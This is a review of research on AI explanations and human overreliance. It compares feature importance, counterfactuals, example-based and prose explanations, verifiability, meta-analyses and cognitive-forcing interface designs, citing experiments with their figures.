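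People can answer questions about a model and its data less accurately with explanation tools than without them. In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners the same census data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Those without explanation tools scored 59.2%, while the four groups with tools scored between 40.9% and 44.2%. People without tools spent nearly 20 minutes on the questions, and the others spent between three and five. Two of the groups had interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder. These groups scored no better than those with static charts and found the work more demanding.

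The gap may be smaller in ordinary work. The people without tools had to spend time writing some of their own code, and the researchers had deliberately included wrong answers that looked obvious on a chart. But the tools did seem to make people think they had looked hard enough.

### Rules, counterfactuals and similar examples

A rule explanation gives conditions under which the model produces a certain result. If the model consists of rules, as MYCIN did, the system can print the ones it used. For other models, developers can train a decision tree to imitate the predictions and read the rules off its branches. They can also search for a few facts about a case that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the other inputs are. The system should show how often a rule found this way holds and how many people it applies to.

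People can easily read too much into a rule. An applicant who learns that the model rejects people who earn under £25,000 and owe over £10,000 may conclude that earning £26,000 would get them approved, but the rule doesn't cover people who earn that much, and the model may reject them too. Applicants may also mistake the rule for the bank's policy, when it is an approximation that fails in 3% of cases.

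*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study of 70 healthcare professionals who edited a model's training data to improve its accuracy. One group saw feature importance scores and approximate rules, another saw information about the data and its quality, and a third saw everything. The third group improved the model most, and the first improved it least. Because the study combined rules with scores, it can't show what the rules contributed. It suggests that people who have to fix a model need to see its data as well.

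A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for an input that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different result. The developers must define "close". Kenny and colleagues say that many methods look for the fewest changes, and that the resulting suggestions are often impractical or fail to persuade people to follow them. This matters most when someone wants to use a counterfactual to get a different outcome.

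A prediction usually has many counterfactuals, and a person who sees only one may think that nothing else would have changed the prediction. *Interpretability Gone Bad* gives the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a 37-year-old first-class passenger whom the model predicted would survive, a much cheaper ticket would have reversed the prediction, and so would a larger family. People are also poor at guessing counterfactuals for themselves. Changing the passenger's age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, because the passenger was travelling first class. People may expect it to, since older passengers were less likely to survive.

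Counterfactuals can also teach people how a system behaves. In another study that Kenny and colleagues describe, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol levels and then took a test without help. Those who had seen counterfactuals scored 63.6%, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for no explanations. This order is encouraging, but counterfactuals improved scores by less than five percentage points over no explanations.

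Explanations by example show cases from the training data that the model treats as similar to the new case. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used a method that retrieves the training images whose patterns of activity in a late layer of a neural network are closest to those of the new image. People can take in two photos of similar birds at a glance, with no scores to interpret. But they may treat the resemblance as evidence that the model is right, even though different species can look alike.

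### Features or examples

Casolin and colleagues report that earlier comparisons of feature-based and example-based explanations had conflicting results. In one, a 2023 study of how people's intuitions affect their reliance on AI, Chen, Liao and colleagues had participants think aloud as they worked. Participants often said feature-based explanations were easier to use, but they made more accurate decisions with example-based ones.

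In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, 274 people identified birds in 12 photos using a reference picture of each species. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's suggestions. The other groups also saw highlighted pixels, two similar photos, or similar photos with highlighting.

| What people saw with the suggestion | Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
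|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photos | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Examples made people more willing to change their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. The two groups that saw similar photos accepted more correct advice than the group that saw highlighting, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers than the group that saw no explanation. These effects roughly cancelled out, and no kind of explanation led to better final answers than the suggestion alone.

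In a second task, people had to infer from the explanation alone which species the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people shown similar photos were 33.6 percentage points more accurate than people shown highlighting. So examples helped people understand what the AI had concluded, but that understanding did not protect them from its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues may have had better results with examples partly because they labelled each one. Casolin and colleagues left the labels out so that both styles would carry similar information. If an example shows both the AI's answer and the true one, a person can see that the AI has been wrong about similar cases. Thinking aloud may also have made Chen and colleagues' participants look more closely. A designer who chooses examples should probably show what really happened in each case and include cases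 that the AI got wrong.

### How people explain things to each other

The methods above start from what developers can extract from a model. The computer scientist Tim Miller started instead from research on how people explain things to each other, which he reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He found that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and much of the later work on explainable AI relies on his account.

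Explanations are contrastive because a person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. Shapley values explain the difference between the applicant's predicted risk, say 0.80, and the average prediction, say 0.30. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody may have expected the average, since it might not match any real case. A designer can state the comparison or, better, let people choose it.

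*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested a contrastive method called weight of evidence, which scores how strongly each input favours one answer over another. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners could answer questions with it, although they struggled with background concepts such as how likely each answer was before considering the evidence. Even experienced practitioners needed a good tutorial. Participants often used all the available views and asked for a way to switch between them.

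People also explain selectively, mentioning only one or two of an event's many causes. Miller's example is a beetle that grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because the wings would not have grown without it but would have grown with only one of the mutations. A method that divides the credit among all three causes does not show that only the temperature was necessary. A short explanation should therefore favour the causes that made the difference between the actual result and the one the person expected.

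The choice can also depend on the recipient. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai, Zhang and colleagues asked people for input on a small sample of cases, then used it to predict which of the model's reasons people would consider relevant and showed only those. The input came from the participants themselves in one experiment and from a panel of similar people in another. The selected explanations showed promise in reducing overreliance and improving decisions, but part of the benefit seemed to come from having the chance to give input, so a company that copied only the selection might see less improvement. Hiding every reason that people consider irrelevant can also hide a model's faults, such as a medical model's use of the patient's ID number.

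Miller calls explanation social because it is part of a conversation, in which a good speaker considers what the listener already knows and keeps to the point. In an interface, this means leaving out the obvious and allowing follow-up questions. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study asked, "can the tool follow up?" Miller also found that probabilities and statistical generalisations usually make poor explanations. An applicant told that the model refuses 97% of similar people learns that the refusal was typical but may still not know the reason for it.

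### Prose or highlighted words

Miller's principles suggest that people will prefer an explanation that resembles their own reasoning. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested this on the task of detecting fake product reviews. The ten people they interviewed about how they judge reviews tended to trust short, plain ones that mentioned both good and bad points, and to distrust long or promotional ones. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews as real or fake and explained each verdict in everyday language.

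The study compared prose explanations with word highlighting, a kind of feature importance that colours the words with the most influence on a classifier. 166 online shoppers saw both explanations side by side for each of six reviews and rated which was better. They preferred the prose on all six measures. The effect sizes, which divide the average preference by how much the ratings varied, ranged from 0.66 for mental effort to 1.29 for ease of understanding. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

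The researchers acknowledge that word highlighting was a weak comparison for this task. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the coloured words can look arbitrary. One participant could not see "a reason between all that highlight".

These ratings don't show that the prose helped anyone spot a fake. ChatGPT had classified every review in the study correctly, so participants never saw it explain a wrong answer. In such a study, a merely persuasive explanation will be rated as highly as an informative one. The researchers measured "decision support" by asking people which explanation had helped them make a better decision, and did not measure the decisions.

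The measures also overlapped heavily. Ratings for satisfaction and ease of understanding correlated at 0.99, and those for trust and decision support at 0.96. People seem to have formed one overall opinion of each explanation and repeated it on most of the scales. The six favourable results therefore provide about as much evidence as one or two independent results.

The study also did not test faithfulness. ChatGPT was prompted to reason with the shoppers' cues, then prompted again to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so people were comparing accounts of two different systems. This design would favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one.

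The shoppers' cues can also be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but later found that they weren't always. An explanation that appeals to this belief will sound right whenever the AI calls a long review fake, even if a real customer wrote it.

Some of the prose explanations did give shoppers something to check. In one, ChatGPT pointed out that the reviewer had described the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. A shopper can confirm that in seconds by reading the review. ChatGPT also said that the praise sounded like marketing, which is much harder to check.

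## Judging whether an explanation will help people catch errors

A designer can't tell from ratings like those of the online shoppers whether an explanation helps people catch errors. In many experiments that do measure decisions, the AI is much better at the task than the people are, so an explanation can raise their scores just by making them agree with the AI more often.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found throughout the earlier research that explanations seemed to help people, but that people would have done better still by accepting every answer the AI gave. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone got 51.1% right, people with an AI and its explanations got 74.6%, and the AI alone got 87.0%. In a study of the nutritional content of food, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%.

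### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Two of their tasks were to decide whether a beer review or a book review was positive. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly, while people working without help in pilot studies scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The third task was to answer 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered 65% correctly and people 67%. About 100 crowd workers took part in each condition. On the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

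One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or one of the researchers had selected. For the logic questions, it was a short argument, either adapted from the preparation book or written by the researchers. Some groups saw support only for the AI's answer, while others also saw support for its second choice. An "adaptive" version added support for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

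People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, and the AI judged 84% correctly. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they judged 89% correctly. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's answer and confidence for any task, even when a person had written the explanations. On the beer reviews, people who also saw LIME's highlighting for the AI's answer scored 88%.

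The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. They increased agreement with the AI in both cases. For example, if a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the interface highlights the praise, a reader may stop before reaching the disappointment.

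Book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have discovered that the AI was not worth following.

The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to work out a better one. With beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a researcher called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But of 409 descriptions of how participants had used the AI's help, only 17 mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning, and 29 mentioned using them to skim the text.

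These experiments tested whether explanations add anything when people already see an answer and a confidence score. This is a stricter test than comparing explanations with an answer alone, but a fair one for a designer who could easily show a confidence score.

### Transparent models and clinical images

Using a model simple enough to show in full does not solve the problem. In the linear-regression experiment mentioned earlier, from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight inputs, and people saw either its estimate alone or its weights as well.

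People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its estimate for a new apartment, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting large errors on unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. Understanding how a model calculates a price is evidently different from noticing when the price is wrong. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary of the study, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

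Crowd workers have little reason to know about apartment prices, so specialists might use explanations better. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read case descriptions, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points when shown alone and by 4.4 when shown with a heatmap over the X-ray.

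Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Their predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. So medical training did not enable clinicians to use the heatmaps to avoid being misled by a biased model, at least in a survey where no real patient's care depended on the answer.

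### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Psychologists have often blamed overreliance instead on mental shortcuts that lead people to settle on an answer and stop thinking. Because accepting the AI's answer takes no effort and doing the task alone may take a lot, an explanation will make people check more only if it makes checking much easier.

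The effort needed to check an explanation may account for many of the disappointing results. Someone answering a question about a passage, for example, may need as much effort to assess the AI's argument as to answer the question themselves. The explanation then saves them no effort, so they either ignore it or accept the AI's answer without checking it.

To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which they could make harder without changing anything else about the task. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and each had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilots. The explanation was a highlighted route to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

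| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | A highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right...") | People overrelied less with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
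| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the AI's mistakes were in large mazes | More obvious mistakes led to less overreliance |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct large maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | The price of getting an explanation | People gave up more pay for a route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

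The written directions described the same path as the highlighting, but people had to trace it themselves. Those who received directions overrelied on the AI about as much as those who received no explanation. Even when an explanation contains everything people need to check an answer, they may not use it because checking takes too long.

In study 3, one version of the explanation turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the study was exploratory, and the group had only 15 people, who each faced about three wrong answers. The result shows that overreliance can fall to zero, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would.

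Two of Vasconcelos and colleagues' predictions failed. They had expected the highlighted route to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, and suggest it did not because those mazes were not hard enough. They had also expected the effect in large mazes to depend on how much people enjoy demanding thinking, but found no evidence that it did.

The mazes were also an unusually favorable test of explanations, because anyone who carefully followed a wrong route would always reach a wall and know that the AI had made a mistake. A doctor checking a list of weighted symptoms gets no such clear sign of an error.

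### Whether people can verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of some computer science problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. For example, a person can check a proposed route through a maze by following it, even though finding one might mean trying every path.

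The same style of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI instead labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader learns the reason for the label but must read the rest of the review to know whether it is right.

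Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer:

| Could people verify the answer? | Results | Did people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so with only the AI's answer and confidence |

The five successes were the mazes and four kinds of question answering. Most of the failures used feature-importance explanations, on tasks such as predicting income or whether a defendant would reoffend.

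The split may look cleaner than it should, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of the decisions were close. They classed written rationales for questions about long documents as unverifiable in one study, but interactive rationales for a similar task as verifiable in another. A stronger test would have had people rate the explanations without knowing the results.

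Their argument does explain why exposing an AI's faulty reasoning rarely helps. An explanation can reassure people when the AI reaches a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible, and it may lead them to reject a right answer that the AI reached for bad reasons. Even when people correctly reject an answer, they still have to solve the problem.

Fok and Weld illustrate this last point with an image-labelling AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people recognise every correct answer. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the AI's correct answers and label the other 90% of images themselves, getting 82% right overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). A person who is right half the time alone would get 55% right. Both do better than they would alone, but the second person still gets 45% of the images wrong, because they can recognise the AI's wrong answers without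 knowing the right ones.

On Fok and Weld's account, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because an argument that proves an answer right does so whether or not the AI used it to get there. They limit this claim to people deciding individual cases. Faithfulness still matters to a developer looking for faults in the model.

Some predictions are impossible to verify when a decision is made. Nobody can confirm today that a borrower will fail to repay next year, so none of the four kinds of explanation would let a loan officer verify the refusal described earlier. An explanation might still reveal that the bank had recorded a debt twice. That would be a good reason to correct the record and rerun the model, but the officer still would not know whether the borrower would repay.

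### Where the accounts agree and how they could fail

The two accounts have a lot in common. Fok and Weld cite the maze studies as support and accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if it doesn't complete it. They expect, for example, that highlighting 90% of a route would still be useful. Both accounts predict that highlighted words will do little to help someone judge a short review, and on both, a person's effort matters more than how much an explanation reveals about the model.

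The two accounts differ most clearly on motivation. In study 4, a larger bonus reduced overreliance although the explanations stayed the same. The cost-benefit account predicts this directly. Fok and Weld mention people's willingness to engage with an explanation, but their theory is mainly about what the explanation makes possible. The cost-benefit account suggests that a hospital could get doctors to check more by giving them more time per case, without changing the software.

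An experiment would count against the cost-benefit account if it made checking much easier, or the consequences of mistakes much worse, and people still accepted wrong answers at the same rate. The result from the medium mazes is a small piece of such evidence. Researchers could reasonably say those mazes weren't hard enough, but they could explain any failed prediction that way unless they measure effort beforehand.

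The verification account would be less plausible if explanations that people could not use to verify answers repeatedly outperformed answers with a confidence score, or if people could easily verify answers with an explanation but made no better decisions. The written maze directions come close to the second case. Fok and Weld can reply that the directions did not make verification *efficient*, but that makes their account very similar to that of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

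Fok and Weld make a testable prediction about a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. If the AI highlights only the route to the exit it has chosen, people can't tell whether another exit is nearer, so Fok and Weld expect no complementary performance. If it highlights the shortest route to each exit, people can compare the routes, and performance should improve.

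This prediction is relevant to the insurer's chatbot. When the chatbot says that a policy covers ten physiotherapy sessions, it could quote the clause that grants them, and the customer could verify in seconds that the clause exists. But another clause might exclude injuries that began before the policy did, and the customer would need to see that one too. Like the route to one exit, the quoted clause supports the answer without ruling out the alternatives.

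A team could apply both accounts in a small test before building a full explanation system. It could give a few people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the proposed explanation, and record how quickly and accurately they tell which are which. It could then compare the time they spend checking with the time they need to do the task from scratch. If the explanation saves little time and reveals few errors, the team has little reason under either account to expect it to help.

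### Puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues tried language-model explanations on two very different tasks, which makes their work a useful test of the two accounts. In their visual puzzles, a person chooses the pattern that completes a grid. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised vision model.

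| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, though no more confident. Seeing the explanation then raised only their confidence. A team that measured only confidence would have wrongly credited the explanation with improving people's answers. The study's design may slightly underestimate the benefit of explanations, since people had already committed to an answer twice before seeing the explanation.

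In a second experiment, separate groups of 20 saw different kinds of help from the start. Their overall scores did not differ measurably. Error recovery was 16.2% for people who saw written rationales and 37.5% for people who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. These rates are based on small counts, 13 and 30 corrections out of 80, because each group had 20 people facing four wrong answers each. The test across all the groups gave *p* = .055, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

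The two kinds of help also came from different models, with Claude writing the rationales and the vision model producing the probabilities. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six out of ten, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that rationales make errors harder to notice or that probabilities make them easier to notice.

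On the law-school questions, the written rationales were far more successful. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions each, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six:

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
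| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's rationales did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Designers hope for this result, and Bansal and colleagues had not found it. Participants still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. They scored higher than the AI, which got 60%, but Cohen and colleagues included no group that answered these questions alone, so the result doesn't establish complementary performance. In Bansal and colleagues' study, unaided participants had scored 67% on questions of this kind.

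The cost-benefit account fits these results fairly well. A rationale about a visual puzzle describes shapes and positions in words, so the reader has to match each phrase to the picture, much as people had to trace written directions through a maze. A law-school question is already in words, so the reader can compare the rationale directly with the text. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

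The verification account needs some adjustment. Fok and Weld classed the written explanations of law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as unverifiable, yet in Cohen and colleagues' study, rationales for the same kind of question raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. The difference may lie in what the rationales covered. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how every option related to the argument in the question, so readers could compare the options, as they could with routes to all three exits. Bansal and colleagues wrote the expert explanations themselves and argued in favour of each wrong option, so a person who saw an expert explanation beside a wrong answer was reading an argument for that answer.

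If this is right, whether people can verify an answer depends on how the explanation is written, as well as on the task and the general style of explanation. But this interpretation was made after the results were known, and nobody has yet compared rationales that cover every option with rationales that defend only the AI's choice on these questions. The experiment was also small, and Cohen and colleagues had not calculated in advance how many people they needed. Their paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery on these questions, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

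Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious. In an earlier version of their paper, they described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. In the current version, they drop the phrase and report that the differences in error recovery on the visual puzzles were not significant. They also give less prominence to a policy of automatically accepting the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than ten points above the next. This policy would have scored 69.5% on the puzzles, higher than any group. They first presented it as the best performer but now call it a benchmark, because they calculated its score from one group's answers and never tried the policy with new people.

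### What hundreds of experiments add

Experiments this small can easily mislead, so it helps to look at many together. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two groups' average performance by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

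People with AI outperformed people alone by *g* = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of people with AI did better than the average person without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone in the same experiment (*g* = −0.35). The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found 0.64 and −0.23 for these two comparisons. Much more capable models have not, on average, produced complementary performance, in which people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

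The negative figure is less certain than the positive one. It rests on 171 results from 54 experiments, because most of the studies never tested the AI alone. Removing eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents also did most of the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and say larger independent checks are needed.

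The advantage of people with AI over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002), which seems to contradict much of the evidence above. But the analysis can't show that adding explanations to an existing AI tool will improve decisions.

The comparison is with people who had no AI. Suppose that people in one experiment score 60% alone and 75% with an AI that explains its answers, while people in another score 60% alone and 70% with an AI that doesn't. The extra five points might come from the explanations, but they might equally come from a better model or an easier task, since the experiments differed in many ways. Crowd workers, for instance, gained less from AI than other participants did. If experiments without explanations used more crowd workers, explanations would look helpful even if they had no effect.

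Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They examined each characteristic of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that some of the links arose by chance. They report the link with explanations only for gains over people working without AI. As the hotel-review study showed, an explanation can produce such gains by persuading people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, without helping them catch its errors. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give the same AI answers to randomly assigned groups and explain the answers to only some of the groups, as Cohen and colleagues did with the law-school questions.

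## Getting people to check an answer before accepting it

An explanation can expose a mistake only to someone who examines it, and people often don't. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that most designs assume people will study each explanation and decide which suggestions to reject. Because this takes effort, people tend to rely instead on a general view of the AI's competence. An explanation can improve that view whatever it contains.

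Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes expert board-game players who used an AI assistant. Many paid little attention to its recommendations or to the explanations added to them, so the explanations didn't help.

Making an answer easier to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes, doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Some people have more to read than they have time for. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, although they could have looked up each one.

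Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a doctor's first impression.

### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 crowd workers. Each person saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the others, it left that ingredient off its list of recognised ingredients and suggested replacing a different one, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photo.

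| Design | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photo |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, with the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Answer first (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation after giving their own answer, which they could then change |
| Wait (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |
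| Ask (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button |

Each person worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. The main results pool the two ordinary designs and the three forcing designs:

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
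| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost because of the AI's mistakes.

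Forcing also did not improve overall scores. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong.

The forcing designs were less popular, although the evidence for this is uneven. People rated them more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences were not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is correlational. People caught more of the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and liked least. A team that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one with which users miss the most mistakes.

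Buçinca and colleagues also split people into two halves by "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half with the higher need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, where the change was not significant. The researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. On the first choice alone, though, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 points. Only the half with the higher need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, even though it benefited more.

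### Making people think or making them wait

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether people need to do something before they see the AI's answer or just need a pause. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week. In one group, a language model would only coach people until their draft contained a position and a supporting claim, and then it would also write text for them. In a second group, people could get text written for them at the same times as members of the first group, whatever they had written by then. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI.

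All participants then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages, without AI help. People who had to earn the model's writing had spent longer on their essays than people with the ordinary chatbot, but they checked the passages faster, so total time did not differ significantly. Compared with the group with matched delays, they also checked faster, found errors about as accurately, and were better at identifying the type of error.

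This suggests that doing some of the work helps more than waiting, but it made people check faster without helping them find more errors than the delay did. The passages used the same sources as the essay, so people who had written more themselves may just have known the material better. Su and colleagues also recruited the matched-delay group later, instead of assigning people to it at random.

What the interface asks people to think about also matters. Language models often show a plan before carrying out a long task, and people can accept a plan unchecked as easily as an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and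 a third group did both.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more demanding. Asking both questions did not help further and may have made things worse. Many differences between groups were not significant, so the ranking is tentative. As with the meals, people's opinions were a poor guide to what worked, because they rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

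People also vary in how much interruption they will tolerate. In a 2026 study of six designers, one called the friction "liberating". Another rejected the friction outright and, without it, had copied the AI's output word for word. The study, *Drag or Traction*, recommends telling users what the friction is for and warns that they can tire of it.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks cognitive forcing leaves the main problem in place, because the AI still picks one answer and defends it. He compares two friends: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you the evidence for and against it. He says a forcing design is still like Bluster, except that it pauses before giving its advice.

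He proposes building systems like Prudence and calls the approach evaluative AI. His example is a tool that helps a doctor assign a skin lesion to one of seven categories. The tool highlights the three most likely categories and lets the doctor explore any of them, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

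The case for checking an answer first rests on how experts make decisions. They usually think of a few likely answers by intuition and then test them. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best formed an early idea and looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives only reasons for its own recommendation does little to help experts look for such evidence.

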